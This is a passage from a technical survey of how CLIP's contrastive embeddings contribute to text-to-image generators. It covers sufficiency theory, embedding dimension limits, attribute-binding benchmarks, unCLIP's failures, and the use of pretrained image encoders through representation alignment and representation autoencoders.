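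The adapter result shows that a generator can easily extract the information in the embedding, which the identifiability theorem did not show. In the tree model, a two-layer adapter can approximately recover the probabilities of the root values from any text embedding whose scores are close to ideal. Roughly speaking, one can infer these probabilities from the caption's scores against a modest number of reference images.

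The model's weakness is that a caption is connected to its image only through the root. If the root has ten values, a caption can only help to pick one of ten subjects. To describe two objects, each with one of ten shapes and one of ten colours, the root would need 10,000 values, one for each combination, and the second term of the bound grows with the seventh power of the number of root values. Attribute binding, a well-known difficulty for image generators, is therefore hard to study in a model like this. Oko and colleagues say that the model may not capture the full complexity of images and text.

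### The simulations

The team generated artificial "images" and "captions" from this model, each a sequence of 81 symbols, and varied how much randomness entered between the root and the symbols. They trained a pair of five-layer encoders with the contrastive loss, froze them, and trained a nine-layer denoiser on the text encoder's output. Because they had designed the data, they could compute the lowest possible error and compare the denoiser's error with it.

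The contrastive loss stayed noticeably above its minimum, probably because training didn't find the best solution, but the denoiser's error was still close to the best possible. This supports the main claim, that a contrastively trained summary can be enough to generate from, and suggests that the bounds overestimate the error that imperfect encoders cause.

But the team also trained the text encoder and the denoiser together, without contrastive pretraining, and this worked well too. They conclude that CLIP pretraining "may not always be necessary in this simulated environment". The simulation wasn't a demanding test of the benefits of pretraining, since the denoiser got fresh captioned examples at every step. A better test would give the denoiser few captioned images and the contrastive encoders many, then check whether the frozen pretrained encoder beats joint training.

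### Why sufficiency does not single out CLIP

*A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (Lin and Mei, 2025) extends the idea to a family of contrastive losses based on other divergences. Lin and Mei show that three definitions of approximate sufficiency are equivalent: the information a summary loses, the extra contrastive loss of the best score built on it, and the average difference between predictions made with and without it. Their main application is to pairs of altered copies of the same image, where the error on a later task depends on the encoder's sufficiency and on how much the alterations affect the answer.

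The lost-information definition is useful here because it doesn't depend on how the summary was obtained, so it can be applied to T5, to random word vectors or to the caption itself. The caption loses no information about itself, so it scores exactly 0, the best possible value. So does any encoder that gives different captions different vectors. T5's token vectors almost certainly do this, and so do the random vectors with positions that Wang, Fan and Pan used in place of a text encoder.

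By the standard of sufficiency, CLIP can at best match other encoders. Sufficiency is reassuring if one has already decided to compress the caption into a single vector, because it means that little is lost. But it isn't a reason to prefer CLIP to T5, and it can't explain why, in the encoder comparisons, encoders that all retained the words of the prompt led to very different results.

Any advantage of CLIP must therefore come from making the generator's job easier, so that it needs fewer captioned images or a smaller network. This might happen as it does in the tree model, where a denoiser that receives the raw caption has to infer the root from the words, while one that receives CLIP's embedding needs only a small adapter. Showing that this favours CLIP would require a proof that other encoders need more data. Oko and colleagues prove upper limits on the error of particular methods, but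 comparing these limits doesn't show which method is better, since either may be loose. A language model may also learn to infer much of the root, because predicting missing words trains an encoder to recognise what a text is about.

### Rare prompts and ranking

The sufficiency measure is an average over captions from the training distribution, so rare captions hardly affect it. Suppose one caption in a million describes an unusual arrangement of objects, and the embedding loses 5 units of information about it. The right images for that caption become roughly 150 times less likely, but the average rises by only 0.000005. People often ask image generators for such unusual arrangements. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025) make a related criticism in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, which is about using prompts to classify images. They point out that Oko and colleagues assume idealised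 prompts and later data that match the pretraining data. Their own error bound includes a term for prompts that don't fit the pretraining distribution.

A more recent guarantee looks similar but concerns retrieval. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, measure how often a model ranks the right match above a randomly chosen wrong one. If $\mathcal{E}(S)$ is this probability and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is its highest possible value, then for some constant $c$

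$$\mathcal{E}^* - \mathcal{E}(S) \le c\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(S) - \mathcal{L}(S^*)}$$

Minimising the contrastive loss thus leads to the best possible ranking. The paper also shows that the gap between training and test loss shrinks as the number of wrong matches grows. Earlier bounds got worse as that number grew, which contradicted what people found in practice.

A generator needs much more than good ranking. In the dog and cat example, a score of 10 for matches and 0 for mismatches ranks the captions exactly as the ideal score does. But with those scores in the formula for $p(x \mid y)$, 99.995% of the images for "dog" would show dogs, instead of the correct 80%.

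Many users would prefer the 99.995%, because cats captioned "dog" are mistakes in the data that nobody wants a generator to reproduce. Classifier-free guidance moves the result in the same direction. A guidance scale of 3 roughly amounts to cubing the ratio $p(x,y)/(p(x)\,p(y))$, which in the example raises the share of dogs from 80% to about 98%. The theory is therefore about reproducing a distribution that most generators use strong guidance to change. An encoder could be slightly worse at conveying $p(x \mid y)$ and still give better pictures under guidance.

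### Whether a dot product can reach the ideal score

The derivation assumed that CLIP can reach the ideal score, but CLIP must compute its scores from dot products of vectors with a fixed number of dimensions. For the dogs and cats, one dimension is enough. If dogs are represented by 1 and cats by −1, in both images and captions, and the temperature is 1.44, the scores are 0.69 for matches and −0.69 for mismatches. These differ from the ideal scores only by a constant.

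Now suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of thing, each with its own caption, and all mismatches are equally unlikely. In a table of the ideal scores, with a row for each kind of image and a column for each caption, any two rows differ by the same amount. Reproducing the table exactly takes 999 dimensions, but CLIP's smaller models have 512. In *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) respond to this kind of limit by representing each image or text with several weighted vectors instead of one. They prove that the resulting similarity can reach the ideal.

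How much a limited dimension costs depends on the structure of the data. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*, write the ideal score, without its constant, as a sum of separate patterns:

$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\sigma_i\,\psi_i(x)\,\phi_i(y), \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term is a pattern that multiplies a function of the image by a function of the caption, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The best approximation with $D$ dimensions keeps the $D$ strongest patterns, and its mean squared error is the sum of $\sigma_i^2$ over the rest. With the 1,000 kinds, all the patterns that matter are equally strong, so 512 dimensions leave out almost half of the variation. For real captions the loss should be smaller, because a few broad distinctions, such as indoors or outdoors, account for much of the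 variation. The theorem does not determine how quickly the patterns weaken for web data, but it indicates that an encoder should first drop distinctions that rarely matter for telling pairs apart.

Stuart and Wolf prove that dot products can approximate practically any relation between images and captions if the number of dimensions may grow without limit and training can adjust the temperature. They also give an example in which too few dimensions cause an error that no encoder can remove, however large. The "image" and the "caption" are single numbers $u$ and $v$ between −1 and 1, and the ideal score is

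$$\cos(\pi(u-v)) + \cos(2\pi(u-v))$$

Since $\cos(a-b) = \cos a\cos b + \sin a\sin b$, each cosine is a sum of two products, so the embeddings need four dimensions. With fewer, the error stays above a fixed amount. So compressing a pair of single numbers into a shared space can take more dimensions than the numbers themselves have.

The theorem of Daunhawer and colleagues also doesn't cover embeddings with too many dimensions, because it requires exactly as many dimensions as there are content factors. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) remove this requirement in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*. In their first experiment, each pair consisted of two lists of 20 random numbers that had only two numbers in common. They trained encoders with three output dimensions, and the embeddings ended up on a two-dimensional surface, leaving the extra dimension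 unused. They prove that this happens in general if training also optimises the temperature and if encoders exist that give both members of each pair the same embedding without losing shared information.

CLIP is far from meeting that condition. In the theorem, matching pairs reach the highest possible similarity and the temperature falls towards zero, whereas CLIP's matching pairs have cosines of about 0.3 and its temperature can't fall below a set minimum. The condition also conflicts with the assumptions of Oko and colleagues, whose bounds require the ratio $p(x,y)/(p(x)\,p(y))$ to have an upper limit. The ratio has no such limit if an image and its caption share a continuous quantity exactly. The two results therefore can't be combined into a single guarantee for CLIP.

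### Pooled vectors and token vectors

These results, like the identifiability theorems, describe the pooled vector that the contrastive loss compares. Oko and colleagues' text encoder outputs only one vector. This matches LAFITE but not Stable Diffusion, which relies mainly on token vectors. SDXL even takes its token vectors from the encoders before they finish computing the pooled vector.

The guarantee extends to the full set of token vectors. CLIP computes the pooled vector from the token vectors of the layer before, so the set must contain at least as much information about the image as the pooled vector does. If the pooled vector is nearly sufficient, the set is too.

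However, the same argument works for every earlier layer, back to the input vectors, which encode only the words and their positions. The input vectors are fully sufficient even in a network with random weights, so the guarantee for token vectors is true but does not depend on contrastive training.

Token vectors may also be preferable for reasons that the theory of pooled vectors doesn't cover. Some search systems represent each text by a set of vectors and compare the sets. According to *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026), a single vector per text can imitate this for a finite collection, but it may need many more dimensions than the set it replaces. The result is about search, but it makes it plausible that some information is also easier for a generator to use when it is spread over several vectors. Imagen's tests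 of pooled and token vectors also suggest this.

A theory of why CLIP is useful in Stable Diffusion would have to explain why training a pooled vector against images makes the token vectors in the layers below it easier for a denoiser to learn from. It would also have to show that training a model to predict words doesn't do this equally well.

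## What CLIP embeddings leave out and whether generated images show it

A text embedding can be nearly sufficient on average and still lose what a particular prompt depends on. If an image generator gets the prompt's meaning from CLIP, it should make mistakes on whatever CLIP's embeddings lose. Most research on these losses concerns attribute binding (attaching each property to the right object), but counting, spatial relations and spelling raise similar problems.

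### What a random batch rewards

Suppose a training image is captioned "a red car and a blue dog". CLIP has to pick this caption out of a batch of 32,768. Hardly any of the others will mention both a car and a dog, so the two nouns are normally enough. Which one is red matters only if the batch also contains "a blue car and a red dog". Similarly, the difference between three dogs and four matters only if the batch has a caption for each, and the exact spelling of a shop sign matters only if another caption quotes a sign that differs by a few letters.

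Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves how little a model gains from binding under such conditions. The proof uses a simplified contrastive loss in which each image comes with its own caption and one wrong one. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the wrong caption contains the same objects and attributes as the right one. For any scoring model $S$, let $\bar S$ be a version that ignores pairing, because it gives all captions with the same words their average score. Then

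$$\mathcal{L}(\bar S) - \mathcal{L}(S) \le \pi \ln 2 + \text{a small term}$$

The small term shrinks exponentially as captions with different words become easier to tell apart. If one wrong caption in a million rearranges the words of the right one, binding can lower the loss by only about 0.0000007, whereas pure guessing gives a loss of 0.69.

A real batch contains 32,767 wrong captions instead of one. At the same rate, a rearrangement of an image's caption would appear in the batch about 3% of the time, and binding could lower the loss by about 0.02. That is far more than the simplified loss suggests, but still much less than a model gains from recognising objects. Lo points out that with unlimited data and capacity, the best possible score does capture binding, but such a small gain pushes ordinary training only weakly toward that score.

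### Tests with rearranged captions

The best-known test is Winoground, from 2022. Each example has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model passes if it gives the right caption the higher score for both images, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) reports scores of 89.5% for humans and 28.2% for CLIP ViT-L/14. However, Winoground has only 400 examples, and some require abilities besides working out which words belong together.

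*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger benchmark, ARO. In one part, the wrong caption swaps the attributes of two objects. In another, it swaps the two objects in a relation, as in "the tree is behind the dog" for "the dog is behind the tree". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) lists CLIP's score as 63% on both parts, where guessing would score 50%. A "bag of words" is a text's words without their order, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued that this is enough to do well on the usual tests of image search.

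Some CLIP-style models even do worse than chance. On a test with rendered scenes, where guessing scores 25%, *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 22.2% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 13.3% for SigLIP. Lo's analysis allows for such results. Always giving the wrong pairing the higher score would barely increase a model's training loss, because rearranged captions would so rarely appear in training.

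These tests compare an image with a text, so they don't show which encoder causes the errors. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) examined the text encoder alone in *Text Encoders Bottleneck Compositionality in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. They trained a decoder to reconstruct captions from CLIP's pooled text vector, and found that it did worse on captions with relations, attributes of several objects, counts or negation. They concluded that many of the errors originate in the text encoder.

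### Information that the vectors contain but matching does not use

Koishigarina and colleagues reached a different conclusion about simple scenes. Using rendered pictures of two coloured shapes and their captions, they trained a linear classifier for each shape to read its colour from CLIP's pooled vector, then tested it on combinations of colour and shape that weren't in its training data. The classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions, compared with 12% for guessing among the eight colours. But when CLIP was used to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

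If both vectors contain the binding, a better way of comparing them should recover it. The team left CLIP unchanged and learned a single matrix $A$ that multiplies the text vector before the comparison:

$$\text{score}(x,c) = f(x)\cdot A\,g(c)$$

Accuracy on the rendered scenes rose from 58% to 95%. On captions of real photographs, the matrix did nearly as well as NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues made by fine-tuning the whole model. Both methods train on rearranged captions, known as hard negatives.

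| Model | Numbers adjusted in the extra training | ARO, attributes | ARO, relations | SugarCrepe, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| NegCLIP | 151 million | 71% | 81% | 75% |
| CLIP with the matrix | 262,144 | 69% | 82% | 74% |

(SugarCrepe is a later benchmark whose wrong captions are fluent sentences, so that a model can't reject them without looking at the image.)

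The conflict with Kamath and colleagues' results may be smaller than it seems. Reading one of eight colours from the vector of a short, formulaic caption is much easier than reconstructing a complicated sentence, so a pooled vector could be enough for the first task but not the second.

It is also unclear whether contrastive training produces the binding information. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) reports that classifiers identified whole objects correctly 60% of the time from text vectors and 71% from image vectors when the networks had random weights, compared with 100% and 96% from CLIP's trained vectors. Much of the information is present even in an untrained network, simply because different inputs produce different vectors.

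The same paper shows how CLIP stores which properties go together. A sum of one vector per object reproduces about 92% of the variation in the text embeddings of two-object scenes and 84% in the image embeddings. A sum of separate vectors for each colour and shape reproduces 84% and 71%. So most of the embedding amounts to a list of properties, and a smaller part records which properties go together. Cosine similarity adds both parts with fixed weights, and the list dominates the result.

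### Whether single vectors can bind at all

Kang and colleagues argue that the problem is geometrical and that no amount of training could solve it. They first require a picture of a car and a dog to be more similar to the captions "car" and "dog" than to the name of anything absent. From this they derive that its ideal embedding is the sum of the embeddings of a car alone and a dog alone, rescaled to length one. A colour can shift an object's embedding only slightly, since a red car has to remain more similar to a black car than to a dog. They take the shift for red, $r$, to be the same for both objects, and likewise the shift for blue, $b$. With $i$ for the image embedding, and leaving out the rescaling,

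$$i(\text{red car, blue dog}) = i(\text{car}) + r + i(\text{dog}) + b = i(\text{blue car, red dog})$$

Two different pictures would have the same embedding, so no comparison with a caption could tell them apart.

The requirements are reasonable, but they don't force the embedding to be an exact sum. They only ask that some similarities be higher than others and that the two pictures have different embeddings. If two embeddings coincide, moving one of them by a tiny amount separates them and leaves every other comparison as it was. Lo proves for a similar set of requirements that vectors with $N$ dimensions can satisfy them for scenes of up to $N/2$ objects. CLIP's smaller models have 512 dimensions, so space is not the obstacle. (Lo's version leaves out some of the original requirements, including the one about red and black cars.)

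Multiplication is one way to bind attributes to objects in a single vector. Suppose red is 2, blue is 3, car is 5 and dog is 7. Adding all four gives 17 whichever colour goes with which object. Multiplying each colour by its object first gives 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31 for a red car and a blue dog, but 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29 for a blue car and a red dog.

Uselis and colleagues found that contrastive training can lead to this solution. They trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes and tested them on objects whose combinations of properties had never occurred in training. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the share of them included in training increased from 30% to 40%. The more successful a model was, the better a multiplicative formula described its embeddings. The formula didn't capture binding in the embeddings of CLIP or of DINOv2,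 which was trained on images without captions. The scenes were far simpler than web photographs, but the experiment shows that a CLIP-style model can bind properties to objects.

A narrower limit may still apply to nested descriptions. Lo analyses codes that build a phrase's vector by combining the vectors of its parts, level by level. With $b$ parts per phrase and $D$ levels, swapping two words at the lowest level changes the cosine by $2b^{-D}$, or 0.25 for two parts and three levels. In 512 dimensions, random interference would hide the difference after roughly two to four levels. The proof for finite dimensions is still missing a step, and nobody has shown that CLIP uses such codes.

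### Hard negatives, fuller captions and word-by-word matching

Hard negatives increase $\pi$ in Lo's formula, so training rewards binding more. This helps, but NegCLIP still scores only 71% on attributes, and the gains may be narrow. *Auto-Comp* (2026) tested NegCLIP and similar models, along with chatbot-style models that accept images, such as Qwen2.5-VL. The chatbot-style models chose correctly more than 88% of the time when two objects had exchanged attributes, but their accuracy collapsed on a test where attributes repeat across objects. Models trained on hard negatives showed a similar trend. A model can evidently learn to reject one kind of wrong caption without learning to bind.

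Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, looked for the cause of poor binding in the training captions, using synthetic data to control what the captions mentioned. Binding suffered when captions contained few attributes, left objects out or described only the most noticeable one, all of which are common in web captions. Neither larger batches nor hard negatives led to reliable binding, but with the right captions, CLIP learned it almost perfectly. A larger batch makes rearranged captions more likely, as the calculation above suggests, but that is not enough if captions rarely mention attributes. This result favours fuller captions as a remedy. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) also improves a contrastive model without rearranged captions, and its largest gains are in attribute binding.

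Another approach keeps CLIP's encoders but changes how their outputs are compared. Kang and colleagues compute the cosine between every word's vector and every image patch's vector, and a small network scores the resulting grid. With CLIP ViT-B/16, this raised accuracy on a test of spatial relations from 30.5% to 63.7% (chance is 25%), but accuracy on ARO's attribute test rose only from 61.8% to 68.1%. *BindCLIP* (2026) matches words with patches differently and tests the contribution of the matching more directly. Removing the information about which word went with which patch lowered scores by 4.7 to 14.3 points on four kinds of spatial test, but by at most 2.6 points on the other four kinds of test, which included replaced attributes. Word and patch vectors therefore contain a good deal of information about location that the pooled comparison loses, but the benefit for attributes is less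 clear.

### unCLIP's cubes and signs

unCLIP is the best place to look for these weaknesses in pictures, because it generates a CLIP image embedding before it generates the image. Ramesh and colleagues illustrate its trouble with colours using the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", which GLIDE handled better. This alone doesn't show that CLIP's embedding was at fault, because the network that predicts the embedding from the prompt could have made the mistake.

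They therefore also had the decoder reconstruct existing images from their CLIP embeddings. The reconstructions swapped the colours of objects and, in one case, got their relative sizes wrong. Since there was no prompt to misinterpret, either the embedding lacked the information or the decoder failed to use it. The linear classifiers' success on simple scenes makes the second explanation more plausible than it first appears. A decoder can usually guess the colours of objects in ordinary photographs, since grass is green and bananas are yellow, so it may never have learned to extract the small part of the embedding that specifies which object has which colour in unusual cases.

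The decoder could certainly extract information that CLIP's matching ignored. In one example, the team used a picture of an apple with the word "iPod" on it. CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and the apple variety "Granny Smith" 0.02%. From the embedding of the same picture, the decoder produced apples and never iPods. (It started from noise computed from the picture, which may have helped.)

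unCLIP also failed at lettering. Asked for a sign that says "deep learning", it produced garbled text. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embedding may not record spelling precisely, and that the tokenizer makes matters worse. The network receives tokens instead of individual letters, so it has to learn from training images how each token looks when written. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because Imagen's text encoder also works with tokens and Saharia and colleagues found Imagen particularly good at lettering.

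OpenAI had kept GLIDE's text transformer in the decoder partly in the hope that it would learn what CLIP misses, such as binding, but it helped little. Yet GLIDE used the same kind of transformer without CLIP's embedding and bound colours better. A likely reason for the difference is that the decoder almost always had the embedding of the image it was learning to reconstruct, while half the time it had no caption. The embedding already supplied so much information that the caption rarely improved the decoder's predictions, so training did little to teach it to use the words. If so, CLIP's embedding did harm by keeping the decoder from learning to use the caption, which was a better source of information about binding.

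### Using generators as classifiers

One can compare a generator with CLIP on the same questions by turning the generator into a classifier. The method adds noise to an image, has the generator denoise it with each candidate caption, and chooses the caption that gives the smallest error:

$$\hat c = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w_t\,\lVert x_0 - \hat x_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

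Here $x_0$ is the original image, $\hat x_\theta$ is the generator's prediction of it, and $w_t$ is a weight for the noise level. The noise is the same for all captions, so any difference in the error comes from the captions.

Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, applied this to Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each task used 1,000 two-choice questions about rendered scenes with two objects.

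| Task | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour is in the picture | 96% | 85% | 94% |
| Which shape is in the picture | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Which colour goes with which shape, both objects described | 100% | 85% | 54% |
| Which colour a given shape has | 73% | 59% | 53% |
| Which size goes with which shape | 99% | 63% | 52% |
| Which position goes with which shape | 74% | 49% | 50% |

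CLIP recognised colours and shapes but did no better than chance at matching colours to the right shapes. Stable Diffusion, which gets its text vectors from CLIP's text encoder, scored 85% on matching them. The vectors must therefore differ between two captions that pair the same colours and shapes differently, since otherwise Stable Diffusion would have made the same prediction for both.

Li and colleagues made a closer comparison on Winoground, between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which share a text encoder. The generator scored 38.5% and OpenCLIP 33.0%, a difference of 22 examples out of 400. This modest advantage can't come from a better text encoder. On captions that exchange relations, however, the generator scored 29.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

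A generator that binds attributes when CLIP can't must have learned to do so from its own captioned images. Denoising rewards binding more directly than contrastive training does. If the caption mentions a red car and a blue dog, predicting a blue car increases the error on that image, whatever other captions are in the batch. Clark and Jaini point to cross-attention as another advantage, because it lets parts of the image draw on individual words, whereas CLIP compares a single image vector with a single caption vector. The experiments don't separate the effects of the loss and the architecture. They also don't show why Imagen did better than Stable Diffusion, though Imagen's T5 encoder may be part of the reason.

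Denoising doesn't guarantee binding, however. When captions described only one of the objects in a picture, Imagen often chose the caption with the larger object's colour, even if that caption gave the colour to the other shape. Under heavy noise, knowing the colour of a large area reduces the error even when the shape is wrong. Classifying is also easier than generating, because a classifier receives a noisy version of the correct picture, while a generator has to arrange the objects from pure noise.

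### Three possible causes in generators

When a generator puts a colour on the wrong object, CLIP's pooled vector may lack information about which object has which colour, the token vectors may contain that information in a form the generator doesn't use, or the training captions may never have included it.

Information missing from CLIP's pooled vector could explain unCLIP's errors, but it can't explain much about generators that rely mainly on token vectors, such as Stable Diffusion, or that have no CLIP text encoder, such as FLUX.2.

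Benchmark results since 2025 fit better with the view that CLIP's token vectors contain the words' arrangement in an inconvenient form than with the view that they have lost it. CLIP did much worse than T5 in the U-Net of Wang and colleagues, but it beat T5 on GenEval in Apple's generator, which processes the text further. The two studies also used different CLIP models, but Apple's generator could not have achieved its result if CLIP's token vectors had lost the arrangement. The experiment by Spingarn and colleagues with averaged word vectors even suggests that recent generators can work out the arrangement themselves.

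To learn this, a generator needs captions that describe how things are arranged. DALL-E 3 benefited from detailed captions, which supports this explanation, although OpenAI's tests measured prompt-following in general and not binding alone. Poor captions may also explain why Stable Diffusion scored near chance on positions, since web captions seldom mention where things are. CLIP's training captions have the same gap, so a generator can make the same mistakes as CLIP without inheriting them from it.

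## Whether contrastively trained image features make generation easier

CLIP's image encoder could help a generator even if the generator learns what words mean from its own captioned images. Features that group images by content might make the images themselves easier to model. unCLIP produced more varied images than GLIDE without following prompts any better, which is weak evidence for this.

Later researchers used pretrained image encoders in two main ways. They trained generators to produce an image's features first and then decode them into pixels, or they trained an ordinary generator so that its internal features matched the encoder's. Both methods also work with encoders that learned from images alone, so researchers can test whether captions matter. If image-only encoders help as much as CLIP, the benefit comes from well-organised image features and not from a link with language.

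### Sampling a CLIP embedding first

*Visual Chain-of-Thought Diffusion Models* (Harvey and Wood, 2023) applied unCLIP's two stages to generators that receive no text. A small diffusion model samples a CLIP image embedding, and a larger one generates an image conditioned on it. The embedding is then discarded. The extra stage adds about 4% to the sampling time. The table gives the FID for 64×64-pixel images.

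| What the image model receives | Animal faces | Human faces | ImageNet (category label also given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 3.53 | 6.39 | 26.5 |
| A cluster of similar CLIP embeddings | 2.56 | 5.24 | Not tested |
| A generated CLIP embedding | 1.83 | 4.73 | 18.1 |
| The CLIP embedding of a real image | 1.57 | 4.35 | 19.7 |

Image embeddings probably make generation easier because images that share an embedding are much more alike than the dataset as a whole. A denoiser has to average over all the clean images that a noisy one could have come from, and the embedding rules most of them out. Sorting the training images into clusters and giving the generator only the cluster label produced more than half of the improvement on both face datasets. More detailed embeddings helped only with enough training. With little training, they made the results worse, probably because the generator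 was trained on too few images near any one embedding.

These experiments used no text prompts, so the improvement can't come from CLIP's ability to process text. But Harvey and Wood tested no other encoder. They cite earlier work in which labels derived from image-only training also improved generators, and they suspect there are better things to condition on than CLIP embeddings.

### Generating a full set of features

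A single CLIP vector can't specify a whole image, so the second stage has to supply much of the detail. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, instead keep one vector for each patch of the image. A frozen image encoder turns an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 vectors of 768 numbers each. They train a decoder to reconstruct the image from these vectors, then train a diffusion transformer to generate such vectors from noise. The decoder turns the generated vectors into a new image.

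Most latent diffusion models encode images with a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder learns only to compress images in a way that its decoder can undo. Stable Diffusion's VAE compresses a picture to 4,096 numbers. The representation autoencoder uses 196,608 for the same picture, exactly as many as the picture has colour values, so it doesn't compress the image. Any advantage over raw pixels therefore has to come from how the numbers are organised, and that advantage is large. A generator trained on pixels had an FID of 51.09, while one of the same size trained on features from DINOv2, an image-only encoder, reached 4.28.

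Reaching that result took some work, because ordinary diffusion transformers did badly with these features. A small one had an FID of 215.76 with these features and 51.74 with the VAE, while a large one had 23.08 and 7.13.

The small model was too narrow. Diffusion adds noise to all 768 numbers in each vector, and the network has to predict that noise, but the small model's layers pass on only 384 numbers per vector. Zheng and colleagues prove that this causes an error that no amount of training can remove. When the training set is a single image, the average error with layers of width $d$ and vectors of $n$ numbers is at least

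$$\frac{n-d}{n}$$

For $d = 384$ and $n = 768$, that is 0.5, and the trained network's loss was 0.52. Making the network deeper didn't help, but making it at least 768 wide did.

The large model was wide enough, but its training used too little noise. When thousands of numbers describe the same object, a network can recover the object by combining them, even if each one is noisy. Let $t$ be the share of noise in the mixture, from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. The team replaced it with

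$$t' = \frac{\alpha t}{1+(\alpha-1)t}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{m}{4096}}$$

where $m$ is the total number of values. With 196,608 values, $\alpha$ is about 6.9, so a half-and-half mixture becomes 87% noise. This change alone cut the FID from 23.08 to 4.81. Training the decoder on slightly noisy vectors, so that it could cope with the generator's small errors, brought it to 4.28.

In *BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model processes the prompt, a diffusion transformer uses the result to generate 64 CLIP feature vectors, and another diffusion model turns those vectors into a picture. In a comparison with about 25 million training images, generating CLIP features instead of VAE values gave better scores on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long, detailed prompts, but a worse FID.

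The team also tried predicting the CLIP features directly, without diffusion. This gave almost the same picture every time, because the best single prediction is the average of all the features that fit the prompt. The experiment supports generating CLIP features over VAE values, but it included no image-only encoder, so it can't show whether CLIP's training on captions was responsible for the advantage.

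### Matching a generator's features to an encoder's

Representation alignment (REPA) changes how the generator is trained but not what it outputs. In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) noticed that diffusion transformers develop internal features resembling those of image encoders, but slowly and never very well. They therefore teach the generator such features directly.

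At each training step, the generator receives a noisy image, and a frozen encoder receives the clean one. Let $h_n$ be the generator's internal vector for patch $n$, taken from one of its early layers, and let $y_n$ be the encoder's vector for the same patch. A small network $P$ converts $h_n$ to the encoder's format. With $N$ patches, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(y_n,\,P(h_n)\big)\right]$$

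Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$ is the standard flow-matching loss, and $\lambda$, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the alignment. The added term rewards the generator for inferring what the clean image contains. Neither the encoder nor $P$ is needed after training.

On ImageNet, a generator trained this way had an FID of 7.9 after 400,000 steps, better than the 8.3 that the same model reached after 7 million steps without alignment. With classifier-free guidance, the final difference was much smaller, 1.80 with alignment against 2.06 without. REPA greatly speeds up training but improves the finished generator less. It works best when applied to early layers. In a 24-layer generator, aligning layer 8 gave an FID of 10.0 and aligning layer 16 gave 12.1, perhaps because the later layers need to be free to produce fine detail.

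### Encoders compared with category labels

In their most relevant experiments, both teams changed the encoder and kept the generator the same. Their generators received ImageNet category labels instead of prompts. The next table gives the FID without guidance.

| Image encoder | Learned from | Representation alignment | Representation autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (VAE only) | Images | 18.8 | 7.13 |
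| MAE | Images | 12.5 | 8.38 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 11.0 | Not tested |
| SigLIP; SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 10.2 | 4.93 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 10.0 | 4.28 |

(Yu and colleagues used SigLIP, and Zheng and colleagues used SigLIP 2. The two columns also come from different generators and aren't comparable with each other.)

Of the image-only encoders, DINOv2 came first in both tests and MAE came last among the pretrained encoders in both. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, which evidently produces less useful features than DINOv2's training does. How an encoder learns from images therefore matters more in these tests than whether it also had captions. CLIP did better than all four image-only encoders trained only on ImageNet, but it had seen hundreds of times as many images. DINOv2 beat CLIP with 142 million images, about a third as many as CLIP had.

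DINOv2 had an advantage because its training data included ImageNet pictures, while CLIP's and SigLIP's did not. This could account for its lead of 0.2 over SigLIP. But training on ImageNet can't be the main reason that features help, because MAE learned from ImageNet too. SigLIP 2 is not a pure test of captions, because its training combined caption matching with caption writing and an image-only objective.

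Yu and colleagues concluded that the best features for generation are those that let a simple classifier identify an image's category most accurately. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) disputes this. Across a large set of encoders, the spatial structure of the features, meaning how the vectors for different patches relate to one another, predicted FID much better than classification accuracy did. Two small changes that pass on more of this structure, including replacing the network $P$ with a convolution, made training faster still. If this is right, CLIP's ability to identify what is in a picture matters little for generation, and a generator mainly needs an encoder whose features capture which parts of an image belong together.

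### Encoders compared with text prompts

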